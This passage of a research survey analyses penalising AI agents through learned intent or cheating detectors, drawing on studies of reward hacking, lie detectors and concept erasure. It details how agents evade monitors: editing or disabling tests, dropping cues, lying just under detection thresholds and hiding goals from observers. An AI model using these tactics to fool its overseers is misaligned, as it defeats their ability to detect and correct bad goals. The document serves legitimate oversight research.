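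Their outside classifier was not trained on edited photographs, so it may have missed traces that a classifier trained on them would find. An accuracy of 15 per cent is also informative when half of the photographs have the attribute, because anyone who knows that the photographs are edited can reverse the classifier's answers and be right 85 per cent of the time. An overseer should therefore train the fresh detector on the finished policy's episodes, as Elazar and Goldberg trained theirs on finished vectors.

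### Erasure without an adversary

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, avoid the contest by calculating the removal directly. They prove that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing an attribute exactly when the average vector is the same for every value of that attribute. Their formula makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X])

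W rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts that part. On a set of short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

The guarantee covers every linear classifier, including ones not yet trained, but no nonlinear ones. Suppose the coding agent both opens the test file and reruns the tests in half of its cheating sessions, and does neither in the other half. In its honest sessions it does exactly one of the two, each equally often. Each action then occurs in half of the cheating sessions and half of the honest ones, so the averages match, and a linear classifier trained with the usual loss gives every session a 0.5 probability of cheating. A small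 nonlinear network can identify every cheating session.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop all nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute without badly damaging the vectors, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They also leave open whether a network trained under a linear constraint would come to encode the attribute nonlinearly. If it did, the network would have adapted to a weakness in the formula rather than one in an adversary.

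### Fresh classifiers in 2026

Recent results are mixed on how much information such methods leave behind. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that with gradient reversal, fresh classifiers recovered less about the sensitive attribute, while AUROC on the main task fell only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.805. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so guessing scores 0.5.

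The type of fresh classifier matters too. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), a linear classifier scored 20.5 per cent on a five-way attribute after the best removal method was applied to a language model's vectors, where guessing gives 20 per cent. A small neural network scored 21.2 per cent, so the leak was slight but easier to find with a nonlinear test.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) replace the adversary with a fixed statistical measure of how strongly the vector depends on the attribute. On biographies, fresh classifiers predicted gender with about 56 per cent accuracy, roughly chance for that data, while accuracy on profession stayed at about 74 per cent. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was only 56 to 61 per cent at the same level of erasure. Simai and colleagues also prove that erasure is complete if the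 vector is independent of the attribute and the original can be perfectly reconstructed from the two together, though they note that real training may not meet these conditions.

A fixed measure can also have blind spots. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) warn in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that too much pretraining can make an encoder's representations too complex for the smooth functions in their measure to constrain.

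Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found a leak that an overall test would have largely missed. They removed information about sex from census records by matching the overall distributions for men and women, then trained five classifiers to predict sex from the result. The best classifier had an AUROC of 0.58 overall but 0.85 among people in the same income class. Men and women in the data had different incomes, and Parikh and colleagues had widened the difference for the test, so to match the overall distributions, the method had to treat men and women differently even when their incomes were the same.

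An overseer could make the same mistake by evaluating a detector on all episodes together. Because cheating agents pass the tests more often, the overseer should also compare cheating and honest agents separately among episodes that passed and among those that failed. Parikh and colleagues also show that matching the overall distributions stops working when the share of high earners in one group changes. A detector that finds nothing on the training tasks may therefore find something once the mix of tasks changes.

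### When the agent supplies the data

Changes to the encoder did not affect the tweets or their labels. An agent, however, produces the episodes used to train its intent model, so it can also affect the penalty by changing that training data.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn their reward function while also maximising it. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy changes, on average, which reward function it ends up with. The process is unriggable if

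Σ_h P(h | π) · E[R | h]

is the same for every policy π. Here h is the complete record of what happened, P(h | π) is its probability under the policy, and E[R | h] is the average reward function that the process infers from that record. The condition must also hold from every point partway through.

The running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine, who settles the question by asking one parent. If the answer is banking, the child can earn a reward of 10, and if it is medicine, only 1. A child who knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine will ask the mother. This holds even if asking her carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right, because 9 is more than 1. If both parents would recommend medicine, the child does best not to ask. In a simulation of that case, the agent avoided both parents and went straight for the banker's money.

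Now suppose each parent is equally likely to recommend either career, independently of the other. The average outcome is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child's choice still decides the outcome when the parents disagree, so the process is influenceable. An uninfluenceable process depends only on facts the agent can discover but not change, as when the parents always agree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true.

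The coding agent can choose its evidence in a similar way. Suppose reviewers always notice when it edits the tests, but notice only 30 per cent of the time when it changes a setting so that the tests don't run. They label the other 70 per cent of those sessions honest. An intent model that fits these labels perfectly gives the settings trick a 0.3 probability of being dishonest, and retraining never raises it. With λ at 1, editing the tests earns 1 − 1 = 0, honest work that succeeds six times in ten earns 0.6, and the settings trick earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. A fresh detector trained on the reviewers' labels would give the trick the same 0.3, because the error is in the labels.

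Armstrong and colleagues propose making a process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened without the agent. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it learns nothing about that reward from doing so. For an intent model, the simplest version uses only episodes and labels from before the run. This amounts to freezing the model, so the agent can still exploit its existing errors. Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and an overseer who keeps correcting the intent model is running such a process.

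Their agents know how the learning process works and plan around it. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a policy no credit for how its current episodes affect later intent models, so deliberate rigging would need an agent that understands its own training and cares about the outcome. The settings trick spreads without such planning because it earns more reward under the current penalty.

### What a fresh detector can certify

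A fresh detector gives stronger evidence when it finds something than when it finds nothing. If it predicts trusted labels on new episodes that the co-trained model scores as harmless, bad goals remain and the co-trained model is missing them. If it finds nothing, that result covers only the kinds of detector, episodes and labels that the overseer tried. Nor does the result rule out a goal that has not yet affected behaviour, as when the tests are read-only, so agents with either goal fix the bug.

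The number of available labels severely limits such a test. Elazar and Goldberg trained their fresh classifier on 166,000 labelled tweets and tested it on another 10,000. An overseer would need about 540 held-out labels to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing 56 per cent accuracy from guessing at the 5 per cent significance level. Training the detector would require additional labels. The held-out labels alone would outnumber the few hundred trusted examples that Beigi and colleagues used.

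A detector also stops being fresh if the overseer uses it to choose between runs. Suppose the overseer trains 20 agents, tests each with a fresh detector on 100 labels, and keeps the agent on which the detector scores the lowest accuracy. If the detector's true accuracy is 60 per cent on every agent, the lowest score will be about 51 per cent on average, by chance. The chosen agent would look clean but be no better than the rest. Testing that agent again on new labels would correct the score, and using a different detector would be safer still.

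Training can change an agent's goal, which is what the overseer wants, whereas in Elazar and Goldberg it could only hide a writer's race. If the goal does change, careful reviewers find no bad episodes, and a fresh detector has no examples to learn from. The overseer could check the detector by adding episodes from copies of the agent that were deliberately given a bad goal. But those copies have not trained against the penalty with that goal, so they may be easier to catch than an agent that has learned to hide its goal.

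### Gradients and rewards

The encoder in the tweet experiments learned from far more detailed feedback than a policy gets from an intent penalty. For every tweet, the reversed gradient gave the direction to move each number in the vector to make the adversary worse. An encoder trained this way can hide information by changing many numbers slightly. A policy trained by reward receives only one number per episode, and training can't reinforce a behaviour that the intent model misjudges until the policy happens to try it. The policy should therefore co-adapt more slowly, and mainly to errors large enough to show up in the reward.

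An agent can still find such errors quickly by trial and error, as Hong and colleagues' Qwen model did against a frozen reward model. The seven-point gap between Elazar and Goldberg's adversary and their fresh classifier is therefore a poor estimate of the gap after an intent penalty, which could be smaller or much larger.

The comparison is closer if the intent model reads the agent's activations. When the overseer uses the intent model's score only as a reward, the activations change indirectly, as the policy learns which behaviour is rewarded. If the overseer instead backpropagates the penalty through the activations, the policy receives the same kind of detailed signal as the encoder did, and can learn to hide its goal from the intent model without changing its behaviour.

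## How a penalty on inferred intent differs from imitation

Adversarial imitation trains a policy to fool a discriminator. If the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, the policy behaves exactly as the demonstrator does, which is the only aim of training. When an intent model detects nothing wrong, the result is harder to interpret, because training may have changed the agent's goal or only changed its behaviour so that the goal no longer shows.

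Imitation also gives the policy a fixed target. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on a task reward multiplied by a discriminator's estimate of how likely it was that a person wrote the answer. In one test, a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty checker, a model rewarded by the checker alone learned to exploit it. Adding the discriminator raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, and the model rarely exploited the checker. The demonstrations gave the policy a particular way of solving the puzzle to match. An intent penalty gives it nothing to match. The penalty makes some behaviours less rewarding, and the policy can move away from them in any direction the task reward allows.

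### Two ways to satisfy a penalty

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a software company that filters job applicants partly by their open-source contributions. Applicants who learn this may contribute more. If contributing makes people better programmers, the filter has raised the quality of the applicants. If good programmers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions raise the applicants' scores but not their skill. Miller and colleagues call the first response improvement, because it changes the true label, and the second gaming, because it changes only the prediction.

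Earlier work did not model improvement. *Strategic Classification* (2015) describes a game in which "Jury" chooses a classifier and "Contestant" then alters the input, subject to a cost function. Jury tries to classify the original input correctly, so Contestant's changes never affect the true label. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) includes both manipulation and improvement in one model and finds that where people manipulate depends on the classifier they face.

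In imitation, the discriminator estimates a property of behaviour itself, so a policy that learns to behave like the expert changes the true label as well as the discriminator's estimate of it. Under an intent penalty, the true label is the agent's goal, and the cues that the intent model uses are mostly effects of that goal. Changing the effects doesn't change the goal, so an agent that learns to leave the test file closed can still have the bad goal that would have led it to open the file.

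### When a cue disappears

Suppose an agent pursues a forbidden goal in half of its episodes, and some cue appears in 80 per cent of those episodes and in 20 per cent of the others. A calibrated intent model, meaning one whose probabilities match how often the agent pursues the goal, then gives the forbidden goal a probability of 0.8 when the cue is present and 0.2 when it is absent. Its average probability over all episodes is 0.5.

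The table shows what happens to that average when the policy changes, both before and after the overseer retrains the model.

| The policy's change | Old model's average | Retrained model, cue present | Retrained model, cue absent | Retrained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Forbidden-goal episodes drop the cue | 0.26 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Only 10% of episodes pursue the goal | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
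| No episode pursues the goal | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the old model, the best of these changes is to keep the goal but hide it by dropping the cue. That policy averages 0.26, which is better than the 0.32 of a completely honest policy, because honest episodes still show the cue one time in five.

After retraining, the concealing policy is back at 0.50. The cue now appears only in honest episodes, so its absence is evidence of the forbidden goal. This reverses the incentive, and every episode now gains by showing the cue, including those that pursue the forbidden goal. If the policy responds, the next retraining reverses the incentive again, and the policy and the intent model may start to cycle.

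*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in coding experiments. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs that pass visible tests, and subtracted λ times a detector's cheating score from its reward. One detector judged the code by its word frequencies. At first it scored a cheating solution higher than an honest one 96 per cent of the time. After 240 steps of training against it, this fell to 14 per cent, so it usually gave the honest solution the higher cheating score. Most cheating solutions no longer contained comments. Of 344 cheating solutions, 339 scored below 0.5, and cheating had returned to 46 per cent of the solutions that passed. A detector not used in training flagged 96 per cent of the cheating solutions.

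### Linear penalties and thresholds

The retrained average returns to 0.5 for a general reason. If x stands for what the intent model observes in an episode, then

Σ_x P(x) · P(forbidden | x) = P(forbidden)

A calibrated model's average probability that the policy is pursuing the forbidden goal equals the share of episodes in which the policy does pursue it, however the policy distributes its cues. With a linear penalty of λ times the probability, the average penalty is therefore λ times that share. Concealment can shift the penalty between episodes, but the policy can lower the average only by pursuing the goal less often.

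This protection disappears if the overseer penalises only episodes where the model's probability is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, the original policy in the table is penalised in half of its episodes. Once the policy drops the cue, the retrained model's highest probability is 0.56. The policy then avoids every penalty without changing its goals, even though the model is correct and up to date.

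In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow worked out when such manipulation succeeds against a fully rational observer. In their example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least one half. A prosecutor chooses what investigation to run and must report the result honestly, and the judge knows how the investigation works. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. Those two groups are equally large, so a defendant with an incriminating result is guilty with probability 0.5. The judge therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, and can't do better by deciding differently.

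An agent can do the same in reverse. Suppose it pursues the forbidden goal in 70 per cent of episodes, and the overseer penalises any episode where it puts the probability of that goal above 0.5. Suppose also that three sevenths of the forbidden-goal episodes look exactly like honest ones and the rest are blatant. The lookalikes and the honest episodes then each make up 30 per cent of the total. Because the overseer can't tell them apart, it assigns each a probability of 0.5 and penalises none of them. So 60 per cent of episodes go unpenalised, although only 30 per cent are honest.

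Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender does best by revealing nothing when its payoff is a concave function of the observer's belief, and by revealing everything when the payoff is convex. The agent's payoff here is minus the penalty. Three smooth penalties compare as follows when half of the episodes still pursue the forbidden goal.

| Penalty on probability p | Goal always visible | Original cue | Goal never visible |
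|---|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| p | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √p | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

A squared penalty is lenient about weak suspicion, but an agent can halve the penalty by becoming unreadable. A square-root penalty rewards readability, but it penalises slight suspicion heavily. For example, an honest episode assigned a probability of 0.03 would incur a penalty of 0.17.

Penalties with an adjustable weight, like the one Beigi and colleagues tested, can have a similar weakness. With a ceiling of 0.3 on the average score and the old model from the cue example, the weight would fall for the policy that conceals its goal and rise for the completely honest one.

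### What the averages assume

The equality between the average penalty and the true share of bad episodes depends mainly on accurate labels. Suppose reviewers always recognise the forbidden goal when the cue is present but only half the time when it is absent. They label 45 per cent of the original policy's episodes as forbidden, but only 25 per cent after the policy drops the cue. The average penalty from an intent model that fits those labels perfectly would also fall, so the policy would benefit from concealing its goal even with a linear penalty and constant retraining.

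Jiang and colleagues show that a reasonable-looking label can measure the wrong thing. They trained some detectors on labels that counted a shortcut only if it succeeded, meaning that the program passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, six of the seven detectors trained this way ranked attempted shortcuts below honest work most of the time, with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.33. The other scored 0.65. The same seven scored about 0.95 or higher after training on labels that also counted failed attempts. An agent that tries to cheat and fails has the same aim as one that succeeds, so success is a poor label for intent. Even the better labels described the final files, and two agents with different goals can produce the same files.

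No label based on behaviour can capture a goal that has not yet affected behaviour. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their penalties, which can act only on hacking that already shows in the model's answers. They suggest looking for earlier traces of hacking in the model's internal representations.

The averages also assume that training compares whole policies, each scored by a model retrained on it. Reinforcement learning instead compares individual episodes under whichever model is in use at the time. In the cue example, an episode that drops the cue lowers its own penalty from 0.8 to 0.2, so training favours dropping it even though the average will recover after retraining. Once honest and forbidden-goal episodes show the cue equally often, every episode has a probability of 0.5 and gets the same penalty, so neither hiding nor honesty brings any further gain. A linear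 penalty with an up-to-date model can thus remove the reward for concealment and still provide no push towards a better goal. An overseer who trained several agents and compared their retrained averages would see the difference between those with better and worse goals.

### The pull of the task reward

A discriminator that rewards imitation can supply the policy's only reward, but an intent penalty always competes with a task reward, which the policy can often earn more easily by cheating than by working honestly.

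Jiang and colleagues measured this competition with a detector that reads the coding model's internal states. They told the agent in the prompt to make the tests pass by any means and explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs, so it had no initial reason to hide its cheating. Some training problems had incorrect visible tests. The table shows averages over steps 20 to 120 on new problems with correct tests.

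| Penalty weight λ | Share of passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

Passing the tests adds 1 to the reward, and the detector's score is at most 1. With the penalty weight λ at 0.5, a cheat detected with certainty still receives 0.5, more than an honest failure can, so the detector's accuracy hardly matters. With λ at 1, cheating eventually disappeared when training continued to between 260 and 360 steps.

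Strong penalties also helped the agent with the task. Honest passes more than tripled, presumably because rewarded cheating no longer crowded them out. Many of these solutions were wrong, but 16 to 17 per cent of attempts under strong penalties were honest and also passed the hidden tests, compared with 3 to 6 per cent without a penalty.

Damani and colleagues avoid choosing a weight by multiplying the task reward by the discriminator's score, so only correct answers earn any reward. Their discriminator can therefore learn from correct answers alone. In a bug-fixing test, the combined reward raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept fixes about as small as human ones. Training on only the task reward led the model to rewrite whole programs, while training on only the discriminator's score kept edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

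Multiplication works less well than subtraction against cheating. If the reward were R · (1 − p), where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure and p is the probability of a bad goal, a successful cheat with p at 0.7 would get 0.3 and an honest failure would get 0. The cheat would get more than the honest failure at any p below 1. Subtracting the penalty can reverse that order if λ is large enough.

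### Agents rewarded for being readable

Two lines of research have trained agents whose reward depends directly on how well an observer can read them. In Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, known as DIAYN, the agent gets no task reward at all. As in InfoGAIL, each episode has a random code z, here called a skill, which a discriminator q tries to recover from each state s. The reward is

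r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the fixed probability of drawing that code. With 50 equally likely codes, a state that fully reveals the code earns log 50, or about 3.9, and a state that reveals nothing earns 0. With this reward alone, simulated bodies learned to run, hop and do flips.

Here both learners are trained toward the same outcome. Eysenbach and colleagues argue that this avoids many of the instabilities of adversarial training, and they report that changing the random seed did not noticeably change the skills. Training a policy alongside a model of its purpose therefore need not cause circling, which arises when one learner gains from the other's errors.

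Cooperation doesn't prevent shortcuts. Eysenbach and colleagues warned that a slight difference in states can make two skills distinguishable, and tried to push skills further apart by rewarding randomness. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) found in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that this was not always enough. When the codes were continuous, DIAYN's simulated ant learned to hold various poses on the spot instead of walking. A discriminator can identify a code from the angle of a joint as easily as from a walk across the room, and posing is easier to learn.

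Other studies trace further problems to the same reward. *One After Another* (2022) reports that the agent stops learning once the discriminator can tell all the skills apart. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a problem early in training, when the discriminator can't learn to separate skills that don't yet differ, and only its output can make them differ. According to *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), DIAYN also favours easily recognised states over wide exploration.

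To fix this, Park and colleagues rewarded the agent for the distance it covers in a learned map of states, while preventing the map from exaggerating real distances. The agent learned skills that took it much further. But *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that the new objective favours moving as fast as possible, which may not be desirable.

DIAYN's agent looks for the easiest way to make different codes look different. An agent under an intent penalty can do the opposite and look for the easiest way to make a forbidden goal look like another goal. In both cases, a small change in behaviour may be enough.

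#### One sign decides

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, used a single objective to train agents either to reveal or to hide their goals:

J = E[reward] + β · I

I is the information that an agent's actions reveal about its goal. It is calculated as KL(π_g ‖ π_0) averaged over the states visited, where π_g is the policy for the current goal and π_0 is the average policy over all goals. If the agent goes left for one of two equally likely goals and right for the other, each move reveals one bit. If it goes up for both, the move reveals nothing. A positive β rewards the agent for revealing its goal, and a negative β rewards it for hiding the goal.

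The agent, Alice, moved on a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. With β at 0.025, she went left or right from the start, depending on her goal. With β at −0.025, she went straight up and turned only at the last moment, a route that took no longer. Strouse and colleagues then stopped training Alice and trained an observer, Bob, who had to infer the goal from her movements and reach it himself. He took about 30 per cent longer when Alice hid her goal.

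In another game, Alice could take a key that fitted only her own door, or hide her intent by making a detour to a master key that fitted both doors. With β at −0.25, she learned to make the detour in about half of the training runs. Bob reached the door before her or at the same time in nearly every episode when she took the short way, but in much less than half of episodes when she had learned to hide.

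Alice was trained without an observer, on an objective that directly measures the information her actions carry about her goal. If that information, I, is zero, no observer can guess the goal from those actions better than chance. Hiding the goal from one particular intent model is a weaker form of concealment, because a new detector may find other cues. But the squared penalty in the earlier table behaves much like a negative β. For a calibrated model, its average equals the squared share of bad episodes plus the variance of the model's probabilities, and that variance is larger when the goal is easier to read. An overseer who chooses that formula could therefore penalize the agent for making its goal easy to read, without intending to.

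Neither experiment shows whether an agent would change its goal rather than hide it. In both, each episode began with a randomly assigned code or goal, so the agent could change only how much it revealed. Eysenbach and colleagues fixed the probabilities of the codes because an earlier method that learned them soon sampled only a handful of skills. An intent penalty, by contrast, is meant to change how often the agent pursues each goal.

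### When changing the goal is easier

There are two reasons to expect an intent penalty to work better than the history of adversarial imitation suggests. The first is that an intent model can start with a great deal of knowledge. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) observes that discriminators for image generators usually learn from scratch and are therefore prone to overfitting, especially with little data. An intent model can instead start from a language model trained on a vast amount of text about people and their reasons, as Damani and colleagues' discriminator did. A few hundred trusted judgements might then be enough to teach it how to apply that knowledge, though they would be far too few to teach the knowledge itself.

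Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) tested how well large language models infer goals without special training, in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*. Each model received a planning problem, a list of candidate goals and some of an agent's actions. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those the model rated most likely.

| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | All actions seen |
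|---|---|---|
| Classical planning method | 45% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3% | 25% |

The best language model nearly matched the specialised classical method when it was given every action. Its lead with few actions is less impressive because it then returned about five goals on average, compared with 1.3 for the classical method. GPT-4o improved very little with extra evidence. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that it relied on prior expectations about which goals are likely, which is worrying if a model has to detect unusual behaviour in an agent. The agents in these problems also weren't hiding anything, and the true goal was always on the list of candidates.

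Jiang and colleagues' results partly support the same hope. The detector that read the coding model's internal states remained accurate while the model trained against it, and the word-frequency detector did not. But a simple classifier also held up for 240 steps, with cheating at 1.2 per cent. It used 22 hand-chosen features of the code and tests, including how many of the expected outputs appeared in the program and whether the program read its input at all. If a program prints memorised answers, the model can't easily change those features without ceasing to cheat, but it can remove the comments. Prior knowledge may therefore matter less than whether the model can easily remove the cue and still cheat.

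The second reason for optimism is that reform may be the easier response. Miller and colleagues show that a classifier can bring about improvement even if it uses only effects of the quality it is meant to encourage. In the hiring example, suppose the filter counts contributions, which result from skill but don't cause it. Applicants will still become more skilled if learning to program better and then contributing takes less effort than contributing at their current skill level. Whether they improve depends on the effort each change takes as well as on what causes what. Miller and colleagues also prove that designing classifiers that encourage improvement is in general as hard as discovering causal relationships, so an overseer can't count on finding a suitable cue by accident.

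For the coding agent, editing the tests was worth 0.9 after subtracting effort, and an honest fix was worth 0.7. If perfectly disguising the edit took an extra effort of 0.3, cheating would fall to 0.6 and the honest fix would win. If it took only 0.1, the disguised cheat would win at 0.8. Only effort that lowers the reward counts here, and a language model may disguise its work without losing any reward. The outcome also depends on what the policy already tries. Even without a penalty, 5 to 8 per cent of the attempts in Jiang and colleagues' experiments passed honestly, so training with the penalty had honest solutions to reinforce from the start. If an agent already tried convincing disguises more often than honest work, training would have more disguises than honest solutions to reinforce.

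## The nearest tests: language models penalised by a learned detector

Several experiments have trained language models against a detector that is close to an intent model. Depending on the experiment, the detector was a discriminator that learned throughout the run, a lie detector fitted beforehand, or a list of penalties that grew during training. Some of the models became honest, and others learned to avoid detection.

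### A discriminator that learns during the run

The clearest success comes from Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with the faulty checker. A model has to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It returns a solution file and a test file, and should leave the tests unchanged. The checker runs the solution against whatever test file the model returns, so a model that edits the tests can pass without solving the puzzle. Damani and colleagues first trained a 3-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's answers, and the stronger model had cheated in about 10 per cent of them. They then trained the smaller model on 15,000 of these puzzles.

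When Damani and colleagues used the checker alone to set the reward, the model cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, and a KL penalty did not prevent this at any weight they tried. When they multiplied the reward by a co-trained discriminator's score, the model cheated about 1 per cent of the time. Cheating rose around step 30, then quickly fell back to near zero. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as the model's work, which removed most of the reward for cheating.

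This explains why the rate fell, but not how far. Suppose the discriminator could detect only whether an answer cheats, and let h be the share of cheating among the policy's passing answers. With 10 per cent of demonstrations cheating, the best discriminator gives a cheating answer a score of 0.1/(0.1 + h) and an honest one 0.9/(1.9 − h). At h = 0.5 the scores are 0.17 and 0.64, which favours honesty. At h = 0.01 they are 0.91 and 0.48, which favours more cheating. An ideal discriminator would therefore have raised the policy's cheating rate to at least the demonstrators' rate. Perhaps the model no longer produced cheating answers, so training had none to reinforce, or perhaps the discriminator could distinguish the model's cheating from the demonstrators' by other details. The result was better than the objective guarantees, so an overseer with flawed demonstrations can't rely on getting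 it again.

Damani and colleagues also tried adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them. Adding a score D has the same effect on training as subtracting 1 − D, because the two differ only by a constant, so this version resembles an intent penalty with λ = 1. It did about as well as multiplying on bug fixing but clearly worse on Countdown-Code, because a cheat that the discriminator recognised still earned the full reward for passing.

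The instability appeared when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained to write short stories. Another language model rewarded it for stories that were better than a human's. Training with the discriminator raised the share of stories that beat the human ones from 2 to 22 per cent, according to a stronger judge that took no part in training. Training on the reward alone gave a slightly higher share, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of human stories.

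In that test, the discriminator's input was a short description of each story's plot, style and tone. When the input was the full story, the discriminator relied heavily on length. The length of the policy's stories then swung widely during training, and the task reward was lower. A policy can easily change the length of its answers, and the theory of repeated refitting predicts instability when the data change this much in response to the model.

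To keep training stable, Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then updated it only when its accuracy on the policy's latest answers fell below 80 per cent. Half of the policy's answers in each discriminator batch were recent. The other half were sampled roughly evenly from all its passing answers so far, which kept the cheating from around step 30 in the training data. They write that these measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

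On Countdown-Code, the discriminator received only the two files, not the model's reasoning, so it could not distinguish a model whose goal is to solve the puzzle from one that solves it only because cheating is no longer rewarded.

### A lie detector that helps to label the data

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied a detector that estimates something closer to intent. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 conversations in which a user asks about facts the model has been given. Each conversation comes with a truthful reply and one that contradicts the facts. Their detector is a simple classifier that takes the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as input. They trained it on 5 per cent of the examples, froze it, and used it to help label the rest. A lie scored 2 if the detector missed it and −1 if the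 detector caught it, while the truth scored 1. These scores represent reviewers who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them to it.

They then trained the model on the labels in two ways. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model trained on the labels scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the labelled pairs, so it doesn't generate replies during training.

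If a policy lied without adapting to the detector, and the detector caught a share t of its lies, the average reward for lying would be 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t. The reward for telling the truth is 1, so honesty would be the better strategy whenever t is above one third. The GRPO policies became honest only against much better detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75 per cent of the lies in the data, the policies lied in more than 85 per cent of their replies, and the detector missed nearly all of those lies. When it caught more than about 90 per cent of the lies in the data, the policies were mostly honest. The threshold was well above one third because the policies learned to lie in ways that the detector missed.

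A policy could not learn to exploit a detector's errors if they were random. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicts its success during training, and that simulated monitors with random errors did better than learned ones of similar accuracy.

In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, policies still had an incentive to lie at high detection rates, because an undetected lie was worth twice as much as the truth. They think the reward model had too few examples of undetected lies to learn what these had in common. With a stronger reward model, the policies needed a higher detection rate to become honest. Their honesty therefore depended partly on a weakness in the reward model that a more capable one might not have.

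#### Less exploration, less evasion

With DPO, the policies lied in fewer than 25 per cent of replies at realistic detection rates. A policy trained with DPO never tries replies of its own, so it has little chance to discover which lies go unpunished. *IR³* includes a related option that selects responses with a high clean score and a low hacking score and amplifies that behaviour instead of penalising the rest. Methods of this kind usually lose some performance. An agent that has to learn a long task by trial and error also needs the exploration that DPO leaves out.

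#### Lies just under the threshold

One GRPO policy, trained with a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies, ended up lying in 93 per cent of its replies. Almost all of these lies scored below the threshold used in training, but many scored much higher than truthful replies do. A lower threshold would therefore have exposed the policy, though with more false alarms. The detector's scores contained useful information that the yes-or-no label discarded. The detector always read the original model's activations rather than the policy's, so the policy could evade it only by changing its text.

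#### What false alarms teach

In the main experiment, a careful reviewer checked every reply that the detector flagged, so truthful replies never lost reward because of false alarms. An intent penalty normally has no such reviewer. Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary test without one, in which every flagged reply earned −1 whether or not it was a lie. The results were similar for detectors that caught between 50 and 90 per cent of lies. Above 90 per cent, where the detector also flagged many truthful replies, deception rose again. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to. An overseer without a reviewer therefore can't just lower the threshold until the detector catches nearly every lie.

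Reviewing flagged replies also takes many labels. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful replies, a detector that catches 80 per cent of lies and flags 1 per cent of truths sends 48,600 replies for review, and training it takes roughly 6,000 more labels. If the overseer had spent those 54,600 labels on random checks instead, a lie would have earned about 0.6 on average, which is also less than the truth earns. The detector saves labels only where lies are much rarer than in this data set, or where the overseer trusts it without review.

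### What the KL penalty contributes

The KL penalty had a large effect when the lie detector caught only about 70 per cent of lies. At KL weights below about 0.05, roughly 90 per cent of the GRPO policies' replies were undetected lies, and lying fell towards zero as the weight rose. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies, the weight mattered much less. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *The Obfuscation Atlas* that KL and detector penalties, if both are strong enough, can together produce honest policies on coding tasks.

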